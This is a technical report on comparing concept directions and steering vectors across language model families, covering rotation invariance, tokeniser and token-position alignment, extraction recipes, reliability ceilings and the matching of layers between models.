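# Do concept directions found in one language model transfer to other model families? Comparing steering vectors across models

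## Concept directions, and why two models' vectors cannot be compared as they stand

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space along which activations differ between text that contains a concept, such as positive sentiment or a harmful request, and text that does not. Researchers use these vectors in two ways. A probe is a linear classifier that detects the concept from the model's activations. A steering vector is a concept direction added to the activations during generation to change what the model writes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of steering in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from its activations for "Love" and added the difference back while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The steered model produced a declaration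 of love, whereas the unsteered model produced an insult.

Kim and Han (2026) point out in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* that steering work typically extracts a new direction for each model, using labelled examples run through that model. Testing whether a direction found in one developer's model works in another's would help show whether separately trained models organise concepts alike. If directions do transfer, researchers would also not have to repeat the labelling and extraction for each new model. But the two models' vectors cannot be compared directly, because they belong to different coordinate systems.

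### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

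Each block computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so every token position has a running sum of what the earlier layers have contributed. This sum is called the residual stream. In this report, activations are the values in the residual stream at a chosen layer, recorded while the model processes a text.

The number of coordinates in the stream, called the hidden width and written d, varies from model to model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 3,584, and Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have 5,120 each. An activation is therefore a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in that space, usually spread over many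 coordinates, and a stronger presence of the concept puts the activation further along the direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as concepts for which earlier work found such directions, but also argues that a single straight line is too crude an approximation for some behaviours.

### A direction in three coordinates

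The usual way to find a concept direction is the difference of means. Take a set P of texts that have the concept and a set N of texts that lack it, record the activation h(x) for each text x at the same layer, and subtract the averages:

v = (mean of h(x) over P) − (mean of h(x) over N)

Kim and Han use 100 pairs of texts for each concept. For refusal, they fill P with harmful requests and N with benign ones. They then divide v by its length, since only its direction matters for the comparison.

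Suppose a model's activations have only three coordinates. Two texts with the concept give the activations (4, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 3), and two texts without it give (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The means are (3, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 1), and their difference is v = (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

Steering replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where the number α sets the strength. With α = 1, the activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 1, 3), and the average activation without the concept lands exactly on the average activation with it. In practice people search for a good α and a good layer. Turner and colleagues added a vector for the topic of weddings to GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1,600 coordinates, and at the best layer more than 90% of the continuations turned to weddings, against about 2% without steering.

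To compare two directions u and v, the standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If a second concept in the same three-coordinate model has the direction (2, 2, 1), its cosine with v is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or about 0.89, an angle of roughly 27 degrees. This calculation works within one layer of one model because the two numbers in each product are measured along the same axis.

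### Rotating a model without changing its output

When the vectors come from two different models, the calculation assumes that coordinate 1 in one model corresponds to coordinate 1 in the other, but nothing in the design of a transformer ensures this. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *SliceGPT* and use the result to make models smaller.

Write one block of the model as

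h_new = h + W_out σ(W_in n(h))

The function n rescales the stream to a standard length, n(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖. This is the core of RMSNorm, the normalisation in many recent models. The matrix W_in reads from the stream, σ stands for the block's nonlinear operation, and W_out writes the result back. Now choose any orthogonal matrix R, meaning one for which RᵀR is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates vectors, possibly with a reflection, and leaves all lengths and angles as they were. Build a second model from the first by changing the matrices that touch the stream:

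| Part of the model | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix (writes the first vector) | E | R E |
| Input matrix of each block (reads) | W_in | W_in Rᵀ |
| Output matrix of each block (writes) | W_out | R W_out |
| Final matrix (reads, gives token scores) | U | U Rᵀ |

If a block also adds a constant vector to the stream, multiply that by R too. Then run the same text through both models.

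1. The first vector in the second model is Rh where the first model has h.
2. Because R preserves length, normalising gives n(Rh) = R n(h).
3. The input matrix of the block computes W_in RᵀR n(h), which equals W_in n(h). The block receives exactly the numbers it received in the first model.
4. The nonlinear operation therefore gives the same result, and the output matrix adds RΔ where the first model adds Δ. The stream becomes Rh + RΔ = R(h + Δ).
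5. The same steps hold for every later block. At the top, U RᵀR n(h) = U n(h), and the token scores are identical.

The two models give the same probabilities for every input text, but each activation in the second is the corresponding activation in the first, rotated by R. The concept direction is a difference of average activations, so it rotates too, and extracting it from the second model gives Rv instead of v. Adding αRv to an activation in the second model has the same effect as adding αv in the first, because Rh + αRv = R(h + αv).

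The raw cosine, taken coordinate by coordinate between the two models' vectors, captures none of this. In two dimensions, let v = (1, 0) and let R be a quarter turn. Then Rv = (0, 1), and the cosine between the two directions is 0 even though the models compute the same function. If R instead reverses every coordinate, the cosine is −1. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs can also bring the cosine to 0. In the three-coordinate example, swapping the first two coordinates and reversing the sign of the third turns (2, 1, 2) into (1, 2, −2), and the cosine is (2 + 2 − 4) / 9 = 0.

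Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters. The test loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation. Random rotations raised it slightly on average because of rounding errors, but the increase was far smaller than the variation between models trained from different random starts. *QuaRot* (2024) puts this result to practical use by rotating models so that each of their numbers fits into four bits.

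Real normalisation layers do more than compute n(h). RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Because the gains differ between coordinates, they tie the calculation to the axes, and the proof fails if they stay in the normalisation. But the next step is always a matrix multiplication, so the gains can be moved into that matrix. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the model computes W_in G n(h), and one can replace W_in by the product W_in G and set all gains to 1 without changing the result. The rotation argument then works.

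LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean of an activation's d coordinates from each coordinate. This singles out the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), which an arbitrary rotation would move. Ashkboos and colleagues shift the subtraction into the embedding matrix and the output matrices, so that whatever enters the stream already has mean zero and the remaining normalisation is RMSNorm. In a LayerNorm model, adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to the stream changes nothing downstream, because the next normalisation removes it. Two vectors that differ only by such a multiple therefore have the same effect on the output when used for steering, even though their cosine similarity may be well below 1.

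Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as free up to any invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions and squeeze others. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that normalisation narrows this freedom. With the gains folded in, an RMSNorm model can absorb only a rotation (with or without reflection) and one overall scale, while a LayerNorm model can also absorb a shift along the all-ones direction. The angles between concept directions in one model are therefore a real property of that model, and only the directions' orientation in the coordinate system is arbitrary.

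Murphy and Brostow add that the argument applies to one model at a time. It proves that a rotated copy of a model is the same model in other coordinates, but not that Llama is a rotated copy of Qwen. How two separately trained models differ is an empirical question, since they could differ by a stretch or a nonlinear transformation, or one of them could lack the concept.

### Unequal widths, equal widths and shared weights

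Models from different families often have different widths, and the raw cosine is undefined between, for example, a vector of 3,584 numbers and one of 4,096. Cutting the longer vector or padding the shorter one with zeros would make the cosine computable, but the result would depend on the arbitrary order of the coordinates. A difference in width also does not show that two models represent a concept differently. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the rotation to rectangular matrices with orthonormal columns, which turn a model into a wider one that computes the same function.

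Equal widths are more misleading, because the cosine formula returns a value that can be mistaken for evidence. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) directly compares feature directions from two text generators, MDLM and SEDD, because both have 768 coordinates and the GPT-2 architecture. An architecture fixes the number of coordinates and which matrices take them as input, but not which of infinitely many rotated versions of the model a training run arrives at. A low cosine may therefore mean that the features differ, or that the same features are represented in different coordinates, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish these cases. Almost any two unrelated vectors in a space this large are close to perpendicular, so even a model and its own randomly rotated copy should give a value near 0.

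The exception is two models that share starting weights. A chat model trained from a base model starts with the base model's coordinates, and further training usually leaves them roughly unchanged. Tsatsos found that, in four such families, the derived models' direction for unsafe requests lay 17 to 35 degrees from the base model's (cosines of about 0.96 to 0.82). Raw cosines are meaningful within these families, but that can't be assumed between families.

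### Favoured axes

Training favors some coordinates over others, even though rotating the coordinates would leave the model's computation unchanged. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues found the same effect in their own model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They also ran a more general test using kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values in a set are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, and they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations.

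They ruled out LayerNorm and found rounding error an unlikely cause, which left the optimiser as the main candidate. Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights in training, scales the step for each weight by that weight's own history of gradients, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Plain gradient descent does not depend on those axes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with each optimiser. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The model is tiny, but *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports the same explanation by showing that a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing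 its statistics nearly eliminates the outliers.

The raw cosine is still not a valid comparison, because there is no reason to expect every training run to favour the same coordinates for the same purposes. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so shuffling a model's coordinates before training produces the same trained model with its coordinates shuffled. Which coordinates end up with special roles therefore depends on the random starting weights and other randomness in the run. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found the most extreme values in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, and in coordinates 2100 and 4743 of LLaMA2-13B, which is a larger version of the same model from the same developer.

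In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurement. They ran 627 sentences through 12 models from six families. For each coordinate in one model, they found the coordinate in another model whose values correlated with it best, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27, compared with 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model before the search. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs, including one pair of models that differed only in their random seed. In a separate series of models, the gap grew during training.

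So the axes are not wholly arbitrary. But the figure of 0.27 comes from matching each coordinate with its best partner, whereas a raw cosine pairs coordinate 1 with coordinate 1, coordinate 2 with coordinate 2, and so on. De Varda and colleagues also fitted the rotation that best matched the coordinates, and it did far better than the original axes, so most of what two models have in common shows up only after they are aligned.

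### Three questions about a transferred direction

The source model is the one where the direction was found, and the target model is the other one. If a method brings the two models into common coordinates, it can map the source model's vector into the target model's space. The result is the mapped direction, while the native direction is the one extracted from the target model's own activations. "The direction transfers" can then mean at least three things, and each needs its own measurement.

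Transfer can be tested in three ways. The first is to compare geometry. The mapped direction should have a high cosine with the target model's native direction, or the angles among several concepts in the source model should recur in the target model. The second is to test whether the mapped direction can detect the concept in new texts. This involves taking the dot product of each target activation with the mapped direction and checking whether texts with the concept score higher. The result is usually reported as the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance. The third is to add the mapped direction to the target model's activations during generation and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

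These three measure different quantities and can disagree in either direction. In the successor models Tsatsos tested, the direction for unsafe requests had turned by up to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC of the base model's probe, applied unchanged, shifted by only −0.011 to +0.027 on his main test set. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the probe's weights, and part of the turn was into directions along which the prompts' activations hardly varied.

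Kim and Han measured all three in models from different families, after describing each direction by its similarity to a fixed set of 300 prompts. Directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.79 among the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between those models and Gemma. Probes trained on the other four models still separated positive from negative examples in Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.97 for mathematics and 0.80 for refusal. The same approach recognised only 1% of the mathematics prompts when the task was to pick the right concept out of ten, so how well a concept can be read depends on the alternatives it is tested against.

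Behaviour is the least predictable of the three. Braun used seven styles of prompt to extract steering vectors from Llama 2-7B-Chat. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well overall, so a moderate cosine with the native direction need not mean a weaker effect. Some behaviours hardly respond to steering even with the model's own vector, so a mapped direction can fail on them even if the mapping lost nothing. A fair behavioural test therefore divides the effect of the mapped direction by the effect of the native one. This report calls the result the transfer ratio, and it is not very informative when the native effect is close to zero.

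## Extracting comparable directions: prompts, token positions and tokenisers

A native direction depends on the model, the concept, the texts in the contrast, the chat template around them, the token positions at which the researcher records activations, and the formula that turns those activations into a vector. If the texts, template, positions or formula differ between two models, the cosine can be low even with a perfect map between the two spaces. A flaw that both extractions share raises the cosine for reasons unrelated to the concept.

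### Contrasts that carry more than the concept

An easy way to build a contrast for refusal is to take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. The two sets usually also differ in topic, length and phrasing. The difference of means reflects every property that differs on average between them, so the resulting vector is the sum of a concept part and an artefact part.

A shared artefact can dominate the comparison. Suppose that, in common coordinates, the two models' vectors are c_A + t and c_B + t, where c_A and c_B are the concept components and t is a topic difference that both models represent in the same way. Let t have length 2, let c_A and c_B each have length 1, and let all three be perpendicular. The dot product of the two vectors is then 4, each vector has length √5, and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. All of this similarity comes from the topic difference, because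 the concept components are perpendicular.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small models agreed about which categories of text were similar. It used 200 short texts in ten categories and averaged each model's activations within a category. The mean correlation was 0.91, but source code and non-English text inflated it because every model places them far from everything else. Without those categories, the correlation fell to 0.81. Shuffling the category labels still gave 0.63 on average, which the paper attributes to shallow statistics such as word length and word rarity.

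The type of question explained why a question's position in the shared space seemed to predict whether Pythia, one of the models, would answer it correctly. Neighbouring questions had the same outcome 90% of the time, against 50% by chance, but Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly. Among the factual questions alone, neighbours had the same outcome 83% of the time, against an expected 77%, a gap too small to detect with 24 questions. A "correctness direction" extracted from the full set would largely have separated factual questions from arithmetic ones.

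Matched prompt pairs remove much of the variation unrelated to the concept. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used pairs with the same question and answer options, differing only in the option chosen, so topic and length cancel in the subtraction. They also randomised whether the answer showing the behaviour was A or B, and "Yes" or "No" where those were the options. Even so, steering often worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and which one varied by dataset. Balancing the examples keeps the letter out of the average difference but does not make a model equally easy to steer towards either letter.

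### What the last token is

For a concept such as refusal, researchers often record activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply starts. In a chat model this token usually belongs to the template. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists templates that end in different ways. Those for Qwen and Gemma follow the user's text with an end-of-turn marker, a newline, a start-of-turn marker, the name of the next speaker ("assistant" for Qwen, "model" for Gemma) and another newline, which is the last token. Llama-2's template adds only a closing instruction tag, so the last token is the end of that tag. When a base model receives the request without a template, the last token is the request's final word or punctuation mark.

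The best token position can differ even between versions of one model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) searched for the layer and position that gave the best refusal direction in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 11 was best in all three, but the best position was the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end after supervised fine-tuning, and the last in the final instruct model. In Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, the last token was best in both the base and instruct versions.

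Choosing the best token position separately for each model gives the strongest native directions, but the resulting vectors may not represent the same concept. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at several positions in Llama2 prompts and found that some track whether the instruction is harmful, while others track whether the model refuses it. Steering with the refusal direction barely changed the model's judgement of harm. Two vectors labelled "refusal" could therefore represent different concepts if one comes from the end of the instruction in one model and the other from the end of the template in another. It is safer to match positions by their role, for example by using the last token of the user's text in both models, and to repeat the comparison at the last token before the reply.

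### One sentence in two tokenisers

Matching by role still requires finding the same point in the text, and tokenisers split text differently. A tokeniser learns its vocabulary from a body of text, usually after preset rules have split that text into rough pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how the results differ. "Dogs" can be one token, or "dog" plus "s". GPT-2's rules always separate "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", whereas BLOOM's allow a single token. GPT-4's rules split "1337" into "133" and "7", while other models split it into four digits.

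Tokenisers split numbers differently, even within a model family. According to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), Qwen and Llama 2 give each digit its own token, while Phi-4 puts up to three digits in one token. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) lists Gemma and Mistral as single-digit models and Llama 3 as one that groups digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counted one token for "100" in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral, which adds a token for a leading space. An activation taken at the last token of "100" is therefore taken at the whole number in Llama 3 but at the final zero in Qwen.

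Differences between tokenisers add up in a sentence like "I ate 3333 pears". *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) compared how two Claude models and Qwen2.5 split this kind of text. Anthropic's service returns only estimated token counts, so the paper inferred the Claude token boundaries from how the count rises as the text gets longer.

| Text after "I ate" | Claude | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Space before the number | one token | one token |
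| 3333 | 333 · 3 | 3 · 3 · 3 · 3 |
| Space after the number | one token | joined to "pears" |
| pears | two tokens | one or more tokens |

The token just before the word "pears" is a bare space in Claude and the digit 3 in Qwen. Counting tokens from the start doesn't align the positions either, since the second token after "I ate" covers three digits in Claude and one in Qwen. Outside researchers cannot read Claude's activations, but the same mismatch in digits arises between Qwen and Llama 3, whose activations they can read.

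Tokenising a word separately can also give the wrong token count. *LLM-as-Jev* notes that SentencePiece, a common tokeniser library, adds a word-start token when it processes a fragment alone but not when the fragment is inside a longer string. The positions should come from the full prompt, including the template.

### Aligning positions, and averaging over them

One remedy is to keep only the positions where both tokenisers have just finished the same stretch of text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by stepping through both token sequences together. If the next two tokens differ, the algorithm adds tokens to the shorter side until the decoded text matches. For "3333", it would pair Llama's "333" with Qwen's first three digits and keep Qwen's activation at the third. The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 test texts, and most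 of the eight failures involved special characters such as directional quotation marks, arrows or emoji. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends the procedure to four models at once and still keeps 91 to 93% of each model's tokens.

These methods assume that the last token of a stretch summarises the whole stretch. They also skip template tokens, which have no counterpart in the other model, so they cannot align a refusal direction read at the end of the template. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the same shared boundaries but pools the activations between them, so it does not rely on a single token.

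A simpler rule uses character offsets. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) pairs each token in model A with the first token in model B that ends at the same character or later. Every token gets a partner, but the partner may include text beyond the end of the first token. In the number 3333, the rule would pair Qwen's first "3" with Llama's "333", whose activation already reflects two more digits. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026), which passes internal states from one model to another, prevents this by letting a receiving token use only sending tokens whose text has already ended.

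In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, a linear map between final layers worked well for pairs of Qwen and Llama models, whose tokenisers overlap heavily (a Jaccard index of 0.64, where 1 means identical). It failed for every pair of a Gemma model with a non-Gemma model, where the overlap was about 0.06. Low tokeniser overlap is a plausible cause but not the only one, because the map also failed between the smallest Gemma model and other Gemma models, which use the same tokeniser.

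When a concept belongs to a whole text rather than to one word, researchers usually average the activations over all token positions (mean pooling). Gabriel and colleagues compared this with using only the first token, the middle token, the last token or the token with the largest activation. In three of their four transformers, the first token had the largest activation in every text. Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token's activation cannot depend on anything that follows. Many models also use that position as an "attention sink", which receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. A contrast computed there would contain almost no information about the text. Mean pooling avoided these problems in the transformers, but in Mamba, which is not a transformer, the last token separated the categories better.

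Averaging has its own weaknesses. Each token counts equally, so the number makes up two of the six Claude tokens in the table but four of Qwen's six or seven. The first token can also leak into the result. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports activations in Qwen up to ten times the median length, especially at the first position. Let s be this first activation, and suppose it is the same for every text. If the texts with the concept have 20 tokens and those without have 10, the difference of means contains

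s/20 − s/10 = −0.05 s

If s has ten times the norm of an ordinary activation, the leftover has half the norm of an ordinary activation and encodes only text length. Excluding the first token from the average or matching the lengths of the texts removes this leftover.

### Different recipes in the same model

The extraction method can change the direction almost completely, even when the model, layer and concept stay the same. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. They counted the written reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the cue, and built vectors to make models mention it more often.

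Their contrastive vector was the difference in mean activations between the model's own faithful and unfaithful responses, as labelled by another language model. The synthetic vector came from templated completions that either acknowledged or ignored the cue. The researchers optimised two further vectors by gradient descent until the steered model assigned high probability to a target text. One target mentioned the specific cue, and the other was a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem.

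| Cosine between vectors for the Stanford cue | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Either of these and an optimised vector | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| The two optimised vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that all four vectors had comparable effects, so similar behaviour need not come from a shared direction. The evidence for this is limited. Only Gemma-3 12B responded reliably to steering, and most effects in the two smaller models were close to zero. In Gemma-3 12B, all four methods raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But the cosines in the table come from vectors built on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA, the contrastive vector raised mentions of this cue by only 6 points,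 with a margin of error of 9.

The cosines matter for cross-model comparison regardless of the effects. If vectors from two reasonable recipes have a cosine of 0.26 within Gemma-3 4B, then a cosine of 0.26 between a contrastive vector in Gemma and a synthetic one in Qwen is no evidence that the models differ. The recipe therefore has to be the same in both models, and it helps to run a second recipe in each to measure how much the choice of recipe alone changes the vector.

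The same extraction method can give models different inputs. In the contrastive method, each model writes its own responses, so both the texts and the balance between the two sets differ. For the Stanford cue on GPQA, Gemma-3 12B supplied 171 faithful and 112 unfaithful responses. For a cue hidden in metadata, Qwen-3.5 9B supplied 41 faithful and 242 unfaithful responses. Templated completions let every model read identical text, though that text may not resemble what any of them would write.

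### The reliability ceiling

Some of the disagreement in the smaller models may be sampling noise. A direction estimated from a few dozen examples would change with different examples, which limits the cosine similarity two models can reach even if they represent the concept identically.

To estimate the limit, split the contrast pairs at random into two halves and extract a direction from each half in model A. Write the results as v₁ = s + e₁ and v₂ = s + e₂, where s is the direction that unlimited data would give and e₁ and e₂ are errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to s. The dot product of v₁ and v₂ is then about ‖s‖², and if both errors have length ‖e‖, the cosine between the halves is

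c_A ≈ ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖e‖²)

The cosine between one estimate and the true direction s is the square root of this, √c_A. The same holds in model B. If the true directions coincide after alignment, the cosine between the two models' estimates is about

√c_A × √c_B = √(c_A c_B)

With c_A = 0.81 and c_B = 0.49, the ceiling is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so an observed cosine of 0.50 would be about 79% of that maximum. Psychologists call this adjustment Spearman's correction for attenuation, and Nguyen and colleagues apply it to the correlations between their steering effects.

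The ceiling of 0.63 applies to directions that each come from half of the data. Using all the pairs halves the squared length of the error and raises each reliability from c to 2c / (1 + c). In the example, the reliabilities rise from 0.81 to 0.90 and from 0.49 to 0.66, which raises the ceiling to 0.77.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two models are independent, which is often false. If both vectors come from the same 100 pairs and the positive texts happen to be a little longer, both will partly encode length, and their cosine can exceed the ceiling. Extracting the direction from one half of the pairs in model A and from the other half in model B avoids this. Neither step exposes a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. If the positive and negative texts also differ in topic throughout, the two halves will still give very similar vectors and a high ceiling, because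 the split measures how repeatable the direction is, not what it represents.

*Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by bamdad, shows why the check is worth running in every model. He extracted a formality direction from 69 pairs of texts, then repeated the extraction on random subsets. When each subset held 90% of the pairs, the average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.97 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B. These values overstate the reliability because any two such subsets share most of their pairs. With 70% subsets, Qwen's figure fell to about 0.6. In Mistral-7B, three comparisons gave −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, which showed that the formality vector was noise. Steering Mistral with it had done almost nothing, which had looked like resistance to the concept before the check. A sentiment direction in the same model was stable at 0.95. The formula for the ceiling needs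 two positive reliabilities, so Mistral's formality vector has no ceiling, and a low cosine with another model's vector would be uninformative.

### Is steerability a property of the dataset or the model?

Tan and colleagues extracted steering vectors for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the model's preference for the answer that showed the target behaviour, and defined steerability as the slope of that preference against the strength. Datasets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on ordinary prompts and 0.59 on prompts with extra instructions. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model, and suggested that this might be evidence of models converging on similar concepts.

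The correlation does not show that the two models had similar directions. Each model was steered only with its own vector, so transfer between them was not tested. Vectors extracted from a dataset with inconsistent pairs would steer badly in any model, which would produce a correlation without any shared representation. Two models are also too few for a general claim, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

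Braun later partly explained the effect of the dataset by studying 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the difference vectors from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Both properties depend on how a model represents the dataset, so they can differ between models, as with Mistral's unstable formality vector.

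The model also mattered more in Nguyen and colleagues' results. On the same MMLU questions with the same Stanford cue, steering had a large effect in Gemma-3 12B and almost none in the other two models. Across the three models, a vector's effect in a test setting correlated strongly with the effect of that setting's own vector (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with how well steering had worked in the setting the vector came from (0.11 and 0.22). Shared test questions inflate the two high figures somewhat, but the pattern held when the researchers split the questions in half. This is another reason to compare a mapped direction's effect with that of the native one.

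## Choosing which layers to compare when models differ in depth

Two concept directions are comparable only if they come from corresponding layers, even when the texts, token positions and extraction methods match. Layer numbers alone don't show which layers correspond. Layer 16 is the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the midpoint of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, and just before the midpoint of the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B. Earlier research suggests that the first layers mostly parse the text and the last ones mostly predict the next token, so layer 16 may have a different function in each model.

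### Similar stages at different layer numbers

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation after every layer. At each layer, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the other texts whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to its own. They measured the similarity of two layers as the share of a text's neighbours that both layers had in common, averaged over all texts. Each set of neighbours depends only on angles between activations within one model, so the models don't need to share a coordinate system.

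For one article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none, so each was closer to a Gemma layer than to the other Llama layer. The overlap between models may not reflect the article's meaning, because many of the neighbours at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

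Across all the models, the best-matching layers were at roughly the same relative depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers). In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other layers, with p-values below 0.005 in a test that accounted for the similarity between neighbouring layers.

Corresponding layers are only approximately at the same relative depth. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, is 48% of the way up, while layer 10 of Llama is 31% of the way up. The mismatch can be larger when the models differ greatly in size. Between Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of the large model matched only a few in the small one. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, but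 that small models can do the more abstract processing in the middle with fewer layers.

The similarity between two models' layers also depends on the text used to measure it. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction following. For a concept such as refusal, researchers should therefore check the layer match on chat prompts.

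### Rules for pairing layers

Let model A have L_A layers and model B have L_B. Four simple rules match layer i of A to a layer in B. The table shows each rule applied to layer 14 of a 28-layer model.

| Rule | Partner of layer i | In a 32-layer model | In an 80-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same index | i | 14 | 14 |
| Same relative depth | i × L_B / L_A, rounded | 16 | 40 |
| Same distance from the output | L_B − (L_A − i) | 18 | 66 |
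| Best match | the layer with the highest similarity score | depends on the models and texts | depends on the models and texts |

For a 28-layer model and a 32-layer model, the first three rules pick layers that differ by at most four. For a 28-layer model and an 80-layer model, their picks differ by up to 52 layers, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

Matching layers by index makes sense mainly for models of equal depth, or for early layers if they correspond one to one. The usual default is to match layers by relative depth, which pairs layer 15 of Llama-3.1-70B with layer 6 of Mistral-7B. If early layers do correspond one to one, however, the match should be closer to layer 15. Matching layers by their distance from the output suits directions that mainly affect the next token, but it leaves the first layers of the deeper model unmatched. All these rules require the same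 numbering in both models, since some software counts the token embedding as layer 0.

The best-match rule can use the neighbour score or centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among texts in one model with the pattern in the other. Both scores work when the models have different widths. But they measure agreement over everything that varies between the texts, and the concept may account for little of that variation. The best match can also be unclear. The late layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B all resembled one another, so many pairings among them would score about equally well.

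### MATCHA: a learned weighting over layers

A fifth option is to learn a weighting over all the layers. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, call their version MATCHA. In their paper, the "target" is the model that already has a probe or steering vector, and the "source" is the model that is to receive it. This report uses the two terms the other way around, including in the description below.

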